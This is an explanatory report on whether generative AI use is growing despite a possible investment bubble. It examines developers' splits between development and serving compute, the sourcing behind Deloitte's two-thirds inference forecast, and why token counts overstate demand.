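# Is generative AI use growing despite an investment bubble? The evidence on computing demand

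## The question and the terms it turns on

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best-known examples. Running it takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and companies have been buying both so quickly that many investors suspect a bubble. Meanwhile, people and businesses use the software more each year. Public debate often assumes that real demand and a bubble cannot exist at the same time.

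theCUBE Research's *The AI Bubble Won’t Burst Because AI Fails* rejects both inferences. Its author accepts that AI works and that businesses are taking it up, then adds that "none of that prevents a financial bubble from forming around it". Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) draws the same line in its title. There is a precedent in the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when, as Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* recalls, companies laid far more optical fibre than current traffic could justify, although traffic was growing fast. An investment is unsound if it cannot earn back its cost, and use can rise every year without rising far enough, or soon enough, or at a high enough price. So the two facts are compatible in principle. Whether the AI boom is such a case is a matter of evidence, and so is what would happen to users if the money ran short.

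Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its market value at roughly $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power supply) of $720–740 billion this year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Anthropic's revenue also grew, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to the share prospectus cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

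### Training, inference and tokens

A language model uses arithmetic to turn input into output, using a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computing that sets or adjusts those parameters. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and changes the parameters to improve its predictions. Later rounds often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

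Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its parameters. It happens whenever a customer asks Claude a question. Developers also use inference in their own research, to generate the attempts that are scored in reinforcement learning and to write training data for new models. Serving compute is inference done for outside users, whether or not they pay, and development compute is all the computing a developer does to make models.

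Developers count and bill this work in tokens, which are units of text or other data, often parts of words. To estimate world capacity, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, may read 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens to write 1,000.

The work has two stages, which differ in cost. First, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results. Then they generate the output one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters and the stored results from memory for each token. In Epoch AI's example of an open model with a trillion parameters, each step moves about 500 gigabytes of parameters. But one fetch of the parameters can serve many users at once. Epoch AI calculates that, in theory, adding users to a batch on a rack of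 72 Nvidia chips keeps raising total output until about 870 users share the batch. According to PitchBook (2026), the difference in cost between the two stages is why the leading developers charge five or six times as much for an output token as for an input token.

Token counts are a poor measure of work done or value delivered, since an agent that rereads a long file at every step uses an enormous number of tokens. The cost of a token also depends on how heavily the machines are used. PitchBook concludes that a price cut without better hardware or heavier use of the machines comes out of the provider's margin, which makes it a subsidy.

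### How money moves through the industry

Some users pay model developers, by subscription or by the token. Others pay nothing, and the developer bears the cost of answering them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay according to how much they use. Nolan adds that nearly half of the revenue reaches Anthropic through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

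Developers in turn rent most of their computing from cloud companies. The largest of these, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, a research firm, puts them at $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. These expenses cover both developing new models and running existing ones, so they do not show how much profit Anthropic makes on each answer.

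The cloud companies buy chips, mainly from Nvidia. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google is partly an exception to this chain because it develops models, designs chips and owns the data centres.

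The main weakness in this chain of payments is timing. Nvidia books its revenue when it sells the chips, but the buyer must recover the price over several years by renting them out. That rent depends on developers, who depend on their own customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and must pay much of it regardless of how much its customers use. Many of those customers can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. As of June 2026, they had contracted to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion in the future.

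When users pay an AI company less than it spends, investors cover the difference. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on a leaked copy of OpenAI's audited accounts, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. In an interview that Harvard (2025) published that December, a scholar of technology strategy argued that AI applications lose more money as they gain users. OpenAI's accounts are consistent with that argument, but Anthropic's results for the following half-year fit it poorly. Anthropic's operating loss shrank to $693 million while its revenue multiplied, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash.

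### Four claims that people run together

A bubble exists when asset prices, or the sums invested, stand well above what the assets' future earnings can justify. For a data centre, those earnings have a simple form:

V = Σ uₜ (pₜ − cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here uₜ is the amount of computing customers use in year t, pₜ the price they pay per unit, cₜ the cost of running the machines per unit, and r the return investors could get elsewhere. The sum covers the years in which the chips remain useful. Growth in use raises u but does not determine the other terms. If competition pushes p down faster than u rises, or if the growth comes after the chips are obsolete, V can fall even as use grows.

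A correction is a large and lasting fall in the prices of AI assets and in the funding that AI companies can raise, so a one-day drop in share prices does not count. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* describes a Friday when an index of chip makers' shares fell 10.3 per cent, partly because Broadcom had not raised its longer-term forecast, even though its AI sales were growing very fast. Share prices follow expected earnings, so they can drop sharply on a day when AI use does not change.

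Four separate claims are at stake in the debate:

- AI assets are overpriced. This is about what investors pay for shares, companies and loans.
- Companies are building too much capacity. The comparison here is between the amount built and the amount that users will buy at full cost, which is the cost of running the hardware plus the cost of buying it.
- Use is growing.
- Use would survive a correction. This is a prediction, and it depends heavily on who pays.

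Evidence of current demand is regularly cited as evidence about whether there is a bubble. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) listed real and growing corporate demand first among analysts' reasons for denying a bubble. A month later another article in Fortune (2025) pointed to suppliers of chips and data centres who could not keep up with orders. Both observations may be accurate, but growing use supports asset prices only through earnings, and a shortage this year is weak evidence of demand for a chip in its fourth year. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, distinguished more carefully between types of investment in The Batch (2025). He judged that AI applications had too little investment and that infrastructure for inference still needed much more, but he was more cautious about infrastructure for training.

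The first three claims can all be true at once, as a hypothetical company, Northgate, illustrates. Northgate spends $10 billion on a data centre that can produce 1,000 trillion tokens a year for five years, after which the chips are worthless. It earns $4 per million tokens sold, after running costs, and usage doubles every year.

| Year | Tokens used (trillions) | Share of capacity | Income above running cost |
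|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | $0.2bn |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | $0.4bn |
| 3 | 200 | 20% | $0.8bn |
| 4 | 400 | 40% | $1.6bn |
| 5 | 800 | 80% | $3.2bn |
| Total | 1,550 | 31% | $6.2bn |

Use has grown sixteenfold, but Northgate has lost $3.8 billion before paying any interest because it built too much. A centre half the size would have cost $5 billion, filled up in the fifth year and earned back exactly what it cost. The other $5 billion of construction brought in only $1.2 billion. If investors valued the full-size centre at $15 billion on opening day because they expected it to fill quickly, they paid more than twice what it would ever earn.

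Whether use would survive Northgate's failure depends partly on whose money the customers are spending, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the company goes bankrupt after the third year and a buyer takes the centre for $2 billion. If customers are spending their own money, the last two years will bring in $4.8 billion, so the buyer keeps the machines running and customers notice little. Now suppose the customer is a start-up that resells the tokens at a loss, with its investors covering $3 of every $4. If the crash that ruins Northgate also cuts off the start-up's funding, its users must pay far more or stop.

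### The argument in premises

Albergotti (2026) concludes in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that money will not be what derails AI. The usual argument for this optimistic conclusion has five premises.

1. Computing is shifting from training to inference.
2. Use is growing.
3. Businesses have adopted generative AI in earnest.
4. Computing capacity is short.
5. Users' own money pays for the use.
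6. Therefore a correction would not much reduce use.

The shift to inference matters because a developer short of cash can cut training quickly but has a reason to keep serving paying users. A flat or falling share of computing for outside users would count against the premise, but a rise in total inference would not confirm it, because developers also use some inference for their own research.

Growth in use would be in doubt if the number of users, or the number of tasks they complete, stopped rising. It would also be in doubt if token totals rose only because agents were reading longer inputs or employees were inflating their usage figures. Axios reports that Amazon closed an internal ranking of token use after staff ran throwaway tasks to move up it.

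Adoption in earnest means that firms rely on the software for work they would pay to keep doing. Trials that never spread, cancelled contracts and savings that failed to appear would all be evidence against it. Axios reports some evidence of this kind. Uber capped its employees' use after they spent a year's budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months, and the consultancy Bain found savings well below projections in a survey of 951 large companies. But both examples also suggest demand, because Uber's staff wanted more of the tool than the company had planned for, and most of the firms Bain surveyed intended to spend more.

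A capacity shortage exists when customers want more computing at the current price than suppliers can deliver. Idle chips or falling rents would be evidence against a shortage. Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is probably outgrowing supply refers to demand at current prices. If sellers charge less than the full cost, a queue does not show that buyers would pay the full cost.

Evidence that users are not spending their own money would include losses covered by investors, heavy use by people who pay nothing, and customers who are themselves funded by investors. A developer's revenue cannot rule out the last of these, because a start-up that spends its investors' money on tokens looks like any other customer in the accounts. The risk is greater when a few customers supply much of the revenue. According to Nolan, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue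 in the first nine months of 2026. A more direct test is how many users pay and how many cut back when a seller stops absorbing the cost. GitHub, for example, moved its widely used coding assistant to billing by use, and Axios describes users' shock at what heavy use really cost.

The conclusion depends most on the premise that users pay with their own money, as the two versions of Northgate's failure suggest. Even if inference is becoming the main use of computing, businesses are committed and chips are scarce, use could still drop sharply if investors have been paying for it. If users do pay for themselves, the conclusion still requires that someone keep the machines running after their owners fail, and that users' budgets hold up. A recession that began in the stock market could shrink those budgets even if no data centre were affected.

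"Not much reduce" is also ambiguous. It could mean that use keeps rising after a correction or, more strongly, that use ends up close to where it would have been without one. If a correction stopped new construction, the first could be true and the second false, because the installed machines would keep serving customers while growth slowed for lack of new ones.

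## How much computing goes to serving users and how much to building models

Optimists argue that developers once needed most of their computing to build models and now need most of it to run models for customers. Customers can pay for each request, whereas money for building the next model has to come from profits or investors, so such a shift would leave AI use less exposed to a funding crash. The usual evidence is a forecast that inference, or running models, will make up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. Figures from the companies that build the leading models fit that forecast badly, partly because some of the work doesn't fit clearly into either "training" or "inference".

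### Where training and inference overlap

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at fixing software bugs. The model writes thousands of attempted fixes, just as it would for a customer, and its parameters change only afterward, when the developer adjusts them. Much of this work would count as inference if classified by what the chips are doing, but all of it would count as training if classified by its purpose.

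Developers also run finished models for their own staff. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. This internal use counts as inference, so it can raise total inference without any growth in outside use.

The word "training" is used just as loosely, often to mean only the final training run, the long computation that produces a released model. Before that run, the developer has already spent heavily on experiments at various sizes, data generation and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that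 disclosed their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model and turned it into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. They assumed 15 to 35 per cent for most training and less for reinforcement learning, because chips are less busy while the model generates attempts at a task. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared the result with development spending from a period one quarter earlier, since a company pays for the computing some months before it releases the model.

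These estimates have wide margins of error. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and it makes up about 40 per cent of the company's estimated total. Leaving out its whole family of video models cuts the final runs' share of MiniMax's development spending to about 12 per cent. Even if all the estimates were too low by half, final runs would still be the smaller part of development spending at all three companies. Their share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending, because experiments waste more rented time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

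Most of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024 went neither to final training runs nor to serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total at $6.8 billion, and Denain and Wu put development at around $5 billion of it. On these figures, final training runs took about 7 per cent of the total and serving users about 26 per cent. The remaining two-thirds went to experiments, data generation and other research. Any comparison of "training" with "inference" therefore depends largely on how that research spending is classified.

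Splitting compute into development and serving avoids this problem, because reinforcement learning, failed experiments and researchers' own agents then all count as development.

### Where the two-thirds forecast comes from

In its technology predictions for 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte forecasts that inference will make up about two-thirds of "all compute" that year, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. Deloitte gives no calculation for these figures and supports them with a single endnote, which cites the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025).

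That article is an opinion piece by the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the companies making chips optimised for inference. He therefore had a commercial reason to expect inference to grow. He wrote in January 2025 that training had exceeded inference by about two to one in 2023, and that a consensus was emerging that the two would be roughly equal in 2025. He gave no data for the 2023 ratio and named nobody who shared the consensus. For 2026 he predicted only that inference would lead by a widening margin. The two-thirds figure does not appear in the article. Deloitte may have extrapolated it from his earlier ratios or drawn on its own unpublished work.

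The sources also don't clearly define the total they divide between training and inference. Deloitte's "all compute" could mean chip-hours, arithmetic operations, electricity or money. Inference uses less of a chip's peak speed than training does, so its share of the same work is larger when measured in chip-hours than in operations. The SambaNova article refers to "AI workloads", which is vaguer still. Neither source specifies whether the total includes older kinds of AI, such as the systems that rank posts on social media, or whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as training or inference. Deloitte acknowledges part of this problem later, when it describes the newer techniques for improving models as a mix of training and inference.

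The figures were stated with more certainty as they spread. Deloitte's press release said that inference "will make up two-thirds of AI compute by 2026". Business Today (2026) repeated the forecast that March, with the one-third share for 2023 as its baseline. That baseline traces back to one sentence by an executive who cited no source, though a reader would naturally take it for a measurement.

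Deloitte's reasons for expecting a shift towards serving users are better than its numbers. Growth in pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has probably slowed because developers are running short of new text and ten times as much data may yield only a slightly better model. Meanwhile, billions of small requests add up. Requests also need more computing than they used to. A model that reasons at length before it answers can use more than 100 times the computing of a simple task such as summarising an email. The SambaNova article gives agents, which keep working with little human involvement, as another reason.

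But Deloitte also reports that post-training, the later rounds that include reinforcement learning, uses about 30 times as much computing in total as the initial pre-training. The figure comes from an article by Nvidia, which profits from both kinds of work. If it is even roughly right, slower growth in pre-training is weak evidence that development is shrinking in importance, because developers have moved much of the work to post-training.

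### The split at each developer

Company figures are a better test, but few are available. The table shows spending at four developers. OpenAI's serving figure is its total computing bill minus the part spent on development.

| Developer and period | Development | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5bn | about $1.8bn | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8.3bn | about half |
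| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9bn | under $3.0bn | under a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% |

OpenAI is the best case for the premise. Its computing bill grew to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes that year's computing as split roughly evenly between developing models and serving users, whereas development took the larger share in 2024. The underlying figures, which come from reports of the company's spending, indicate that the serving share about doubled in a year.

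The shift may be larger than the table shows, because OpenAI's bill probably leaves out some of the computing that serves its models. Microsoft sells access to those models from its own data centres, and before 2026 it passed 20 per cent of the revenue to OpenAI and paid for the computing itself. Epoch AI estimates that this computing might equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding a full quarter would raise the serving share for OpenAI's models in 2025 from half to about 60 per cent. The table also understates the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude. Its rows therefore already include that work, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

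Epoch AI calculated the Anthropic figures for 2025 from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The site reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. On revenue of $4.5 billion, those direct costs come to $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treats all of it as spending on inference, the computing used to serve users. If Anthropic also counted customer support or payment fees as direct costs, it spent less than this on inference.

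The total of $6.8 billion is plausible. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports figures from the company's amended prospectus showing computing and infrastructure expenses of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. That would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is consistent with a computing bill that has been growing about fourfold a year.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing breaks down the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving Claude's customers.

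Any such division is an estimate, because a developer can use the same rented chips to answer customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and must choose a rule for splitting the cost. It must also decide how to classify chips kept idle for busy hours, and whether users of the free version count as customers. If Anthropic treats free use as a marketing expense, for instance, its serving compute is larger than the reported share. But serving would reach Deloitte's two-thirds only if Anthropic had put another $3 billion of serving costs, a third of the entire bill, under other headings.

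A purpose can also account for a larger share of spending than of chips if a company uses its more expensive chips mainly for that purpose. Computing costs can vary within a single company. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost computing on short contracts.

Anthropic's serving share therefore seems to have fallen from 40 per cent in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, while its revenue multiplied. The two figures rest on different methods, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign of a rise. Anthropic may have spent about as much on serving in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so serving probably grew in absolute terms, but development seems to have grown at least as fast.

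Z.ai and MiniMax spent far more on development than on serving users, as one might expect of young companies with revenue of $27 million and $53 million in the periods shown. Their accounts also leave out some use of their models. For example, Z.ai publishes the parameters of its leading model, so other companies can run it on their own machines, and that use would not appear in any developer's accounts.

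For Google, the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used computing equal to about 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025. It treats the research spending of Google's parent, Alphabet, as weak evidence that about a million of those went to development. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40 per cent of all Google's computing, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100s based on Epoch AI's estimate of Google's working machines. Development might therefore take anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent of the laboratory's computing, which is more than half even at the low end.

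### One set of machines, several shares

Deloitte's forecast covers the whole world, so inference could account for most computing worldwide even if it doesn't at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI), and the laboratories inside Google and Meta.

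By then, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. Its later estimates for the five developers total about 6.1 million, including 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. That is 38 per cent of the world total with a three-month delay and about half with a six-month delay, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, which own most of their machines.

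The OpenAI figure is the most certain. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. DeepMind's figure could plausibly be between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how much of its computing capacity DeepMind gets.

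Much less is known about how everyone else uses their chips. Epoch AI suggests they go to smaller developers of language models, companies running openly published models, and work on images, sound, biology and robotics. Another large use is recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online. By outside estimates, recommenders use roughly half of Meta's AI computing, and Meta says the trillions of recommendations its AI makes each day have raised its revenue. Recommenders do an enormous amount of inference, but they are mostly a different business from generative AI, so their growth would not be evidence that generative AI use is growing.

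A worked example shows how much the choice of total matters. Suppose the five leading developers have 6 million H100-equivalents and everyone else has 10 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates. The other numbers are invented. The leading developers use 2.4 million for serving users and 3.6 million for development, and half of the development computing is inference. Everyone else uses 4 million for recommender systems, with 3.6 million making recommendations and 0.4 million for training. They use the remaining 6 million for generative AI, including 4.4 million for answering users' requests.

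| Computing included | Total (millions) | Inference (millions) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers, serving only | 6.0 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Leading developers, including inference inside development | 6.0 | 4.2 | 70% |
| All generative AI, serving only | 12.0 | 6.8 | 57% |
| All AI, including recommenders but not inference inside development | 16.0 | 10.4 | 65% |

Each chip is used for the same purpose in every row. In the last row, the share of the world's computing that goes to serving users nearly matches Deloitte's two-thirds, even though the leading developers use most of their computing to build models. If other users of generative AI did more training than this example assumes, that share would again be below half, and no published count rules that out.

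McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference could make up more than 40 per cent of data-centre demand in 2030. That share can't be compared directly with Deloitte's two-thirds for 2026, because McKinsey measures power and includes computing that involves no AI, which accounts for 38.3 of the 82.3 gigawatts in its figures for 2025. McKinsey expects inference to grow by 35 per cent a year and total demand to reach 219 gigawatts in 2030. These forecasts imply that inference needed about 20 gigawatts in 2025, or some 45 per cent of the power for AI, which roughly agrees with Deloitte's figure for that year. The agreement adds little evidence, however, unless McKinsey has measurements that Deloitte lacked.

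If the five leading developers have 38 per cent of the world's computing and use 40 per cent of it to serve users, everyone else must use about 83 per cent of theirs for inference for Deloitte's worldwide figure of two-thirds to be right. This is possible, given how many recommender systems and openly published models are in use, but it becomes less likely as the leading developers' share of computing grows. Epoch AI expects computing to grow about fourfold at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and about threefold worldwide. If the other three keep their share of the world total and all five still use 40 per cent of their computing for serving, everyone else would need to use about 88 per cent of theirs for inference.

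The leading developers could eventually hold most of the world's AI computing. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of it, quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, and hold about 80 per cent within five years. The world's split between serving users and building models would then be close to theirs, so any difference between the two splits may be temporary. Epoch AI offers the projection as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last without an economic transformation.

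### A smaller share of a larger total

OpenAI's spending on model development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, even though development fell from about 74 per cent of its computing bill to about half. The whole bill grew to 2.4 times its 2024 size, which more than offset the smaller share. A falling training share therefore does not by itself show that model-building is becoming a minor expense, although supporters of the premise often read it that way.

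The same holds for Deloitte's forecast. If training's share of all computing falls from half in 2025 to a third in 2026, the amount of computing used for training shrinks only if the total grows by less than 50 per cent. With the threefold growth that Epoch AI expects, training would double. Deloitte expects demand for computing to grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030, which would roughly triple training in 2026. Deloitte takes that growth rate from an Epoch AI article about the electricity that frontier training will need.

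OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if two-thirds of that went to serving users, the remaining $16.7 billion would be twice what the company spent on development in 2025. Development spending could therefore grow even as its share of the total fell, and someone would still have to fund it.

### How much of the shift anyone has measured

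The evidence for a shift toward serving users comes mainly from one company's spending over one year. OpenAI's share of computing used to serve users rose from about a quarter to about half, according to figures in press reports. By contrast, Anthropic's share was under a third in the first half of 2026. That figure is more recent and comes from a regulatory filing, but it covers only one developer, and a year of heavy investment in new models could temporarily lower any company's share.

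Every worldwide number in the series, including the one for 2023, is a forecast or an unsupported statement. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning computing in 2025 went to its cloud business, but that share can't all be counted as serving users, because cloud customers also build models. Anthropic, for example, rents Google's chips and uses some of that computing to develop its models.

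The evidence is much stronger that serving has grown in absolute terms. OpenAI's spending on it rose more than fourfold in 2025, from about $1.8 billion to $8.3 billion, and Anthropic may have doubled the pace of its own spending in early 2026. This supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. The leading developers now run very large services for outside users, alongside development programmes that cost about as much as serving at OpenAI and more than twice as much at Anthropic.

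## How fast use is growing

OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more on serving users than they did in 2024, but computing bills measure use only indirectly. More direct measures also show growth, though at widely different rates. Token counts, the most quoted of these measures, have been rising four- to sevenfold a year. The computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka argues that the true rate is closer to two- or threefold, and that even this may not have held after companies began to economise in the spring of 2026.

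### What each measure counts

Take a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot 20 questions a week. A year later the bookkeeper still asks 20 questions, but also has an agent reconcile five accounts a week. The agent sends the model 30 requests per account and rereads much of the ledger each time. The employer pays a flat fee for the chatbot and pays for the agent by the token. With made-up but plausible numbers, the change looks like this:

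| Measure | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | none |
| Tasks a week | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Employer's monthly bill | $20 | $33 | 1.65 times |
| Requests a week | 20 | 170 | 8.5 times |
| Tokens a week | 40,000 | 3.04 million | 76 times |

Developers usually report a chatbot's audience as weekly users, the people who used it at least once in seven days. That count leaves out the bookkeeper's agent, and someone who uses two chatbots is counted twice. It must also level off once most willing people have joined, however much each of them uses chatbots. A stricter count includes only paying users. OpenAI had more than 100 million of them by the end of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal.

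Request counts overstate the spread of agents, because one job can take dozens of requests. Token counts come closest to measuring the work the machines do, but they treat a token from a very cheap model the same as one from a model that costs over 100 times as much. Users want tasks done, but nobody counts tasks across the industry, partly because there is no agreed unit. Reconciling one account and closing a company's books could each count as one task.

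Revenue measures what customers will pay, which filters out idle and unwanted use. But it also leaves out free users, and a price cut can lower revenue while use rises.

### The published figures

The survey *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) compiles most of the public token counts. The table adds the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

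| Series | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 480 trillion tokens a month, May 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | 6.7 times |
| OpenRouter | about 5 trillion tokens a week, spring 2025 | over 31 trillion a week, late May 2026 | 4 to 6 times |
| Microsoft Foundry | – | up about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 | 2.9 times |
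| China, national total | about 30 trillion tokens a day, mid-2025 | about 180 trillion a day, February 2026 | about 15 times |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue | about $5bn, third quarter of 2025 | $27.0bn, third quarter of 2026 | a little over 5 times |

Google's count is the largest from any one company. It equals about 400,000 tokens a month for every person alive, so most of it can't be text that people read. Growth has been uneven. Google's two intermediate figures were 980 trillion in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October. The count doubled in two months, rose by a third in the next three, and then grew about two and a half times in seven. Growth over those last seven months is equivalent to 4.7 times a year, well below the headline rate.

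Google's income has not grown at the same rate as its token count. Revenue at its cloud business rose 82 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, its chief executive reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). The two need not match, because the cloud business sells much besides generative AI and many of Google's tokens go into free products. But the token count would have been a very poor guide to earnings.

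OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers use models from many companies. Its figures are useful because it favours no single model company, but its weekly token total is only about 4 per cent of Google's. In late 2025 it handled just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers had recently averaged 8.6 trillion, according to the investment firm a16z. OpenRouter's volume rose by perhaps 40 per cent between the spring and the end of 2025, then more than quadrupled by May 2026.

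Microsoft's figure covers Foundry, a service for businesses that build their own software on AI models. It is the slowest-growing of the four token series, and arguably the best guide to deliberate business use, because customers have to decide to build something. The Chinese total comes from outside trackers and is the least certain. It also includes a lot of video. A ten-second clip uses about 350,000 tokens, as many as 39 of the ordinary requests in Epoch AI's example.

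The revenue figures come from better records. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to the filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gave a slightly lower preliminary figure in October. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but it told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion.

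Customers' total spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was probably higher than $27 billion, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, are much less reliable. In late September, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Six weeks later, Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) put it at $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting. OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is $40 billion. By comparing run rates from different articles, a reader could find growth of 40 per cent, or a steep decline, even if sales had not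 changed.

### Matsuoka's case against token counts

Matsuoka gives five reasons why token counts flatter demand:

- **Output that nobody asked for.** Google puts AI summaries above search results, so a person looking for a link sets off inference without choosing to. Growth in such tokens reflects Google's decisions about its products.
- **Migration between platforms.** When a company moves its traffic to OpenRouter from a developer's own service, OpenRouter's count rises and the world's does not.
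- **Prices below cost.** Some use, especially in China's price war, would disappear if sellers charged what the service costs them.
- **Rereading.** Agents go back over the same text at every step, and Matsuoka expects customers to cut these tokens first.
- **Selective disclosure.** Companies publish token counts when the counts are spectacular. The figures from mid-2026 also compare a market full of agents with one that had few, which captures growth at its steepest.

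Rereading can greatly increase the number of tokens an agent processes. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, works through 20 steps, writes 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads everything so far before the next. It reads 10,000 tokens at the first step and 29,000 at the last, for a total of 390,000. Including the 20,000 tokens it writes, the job uses 410,000 tokens, although it involves only 30,000 tokens of distinct text.

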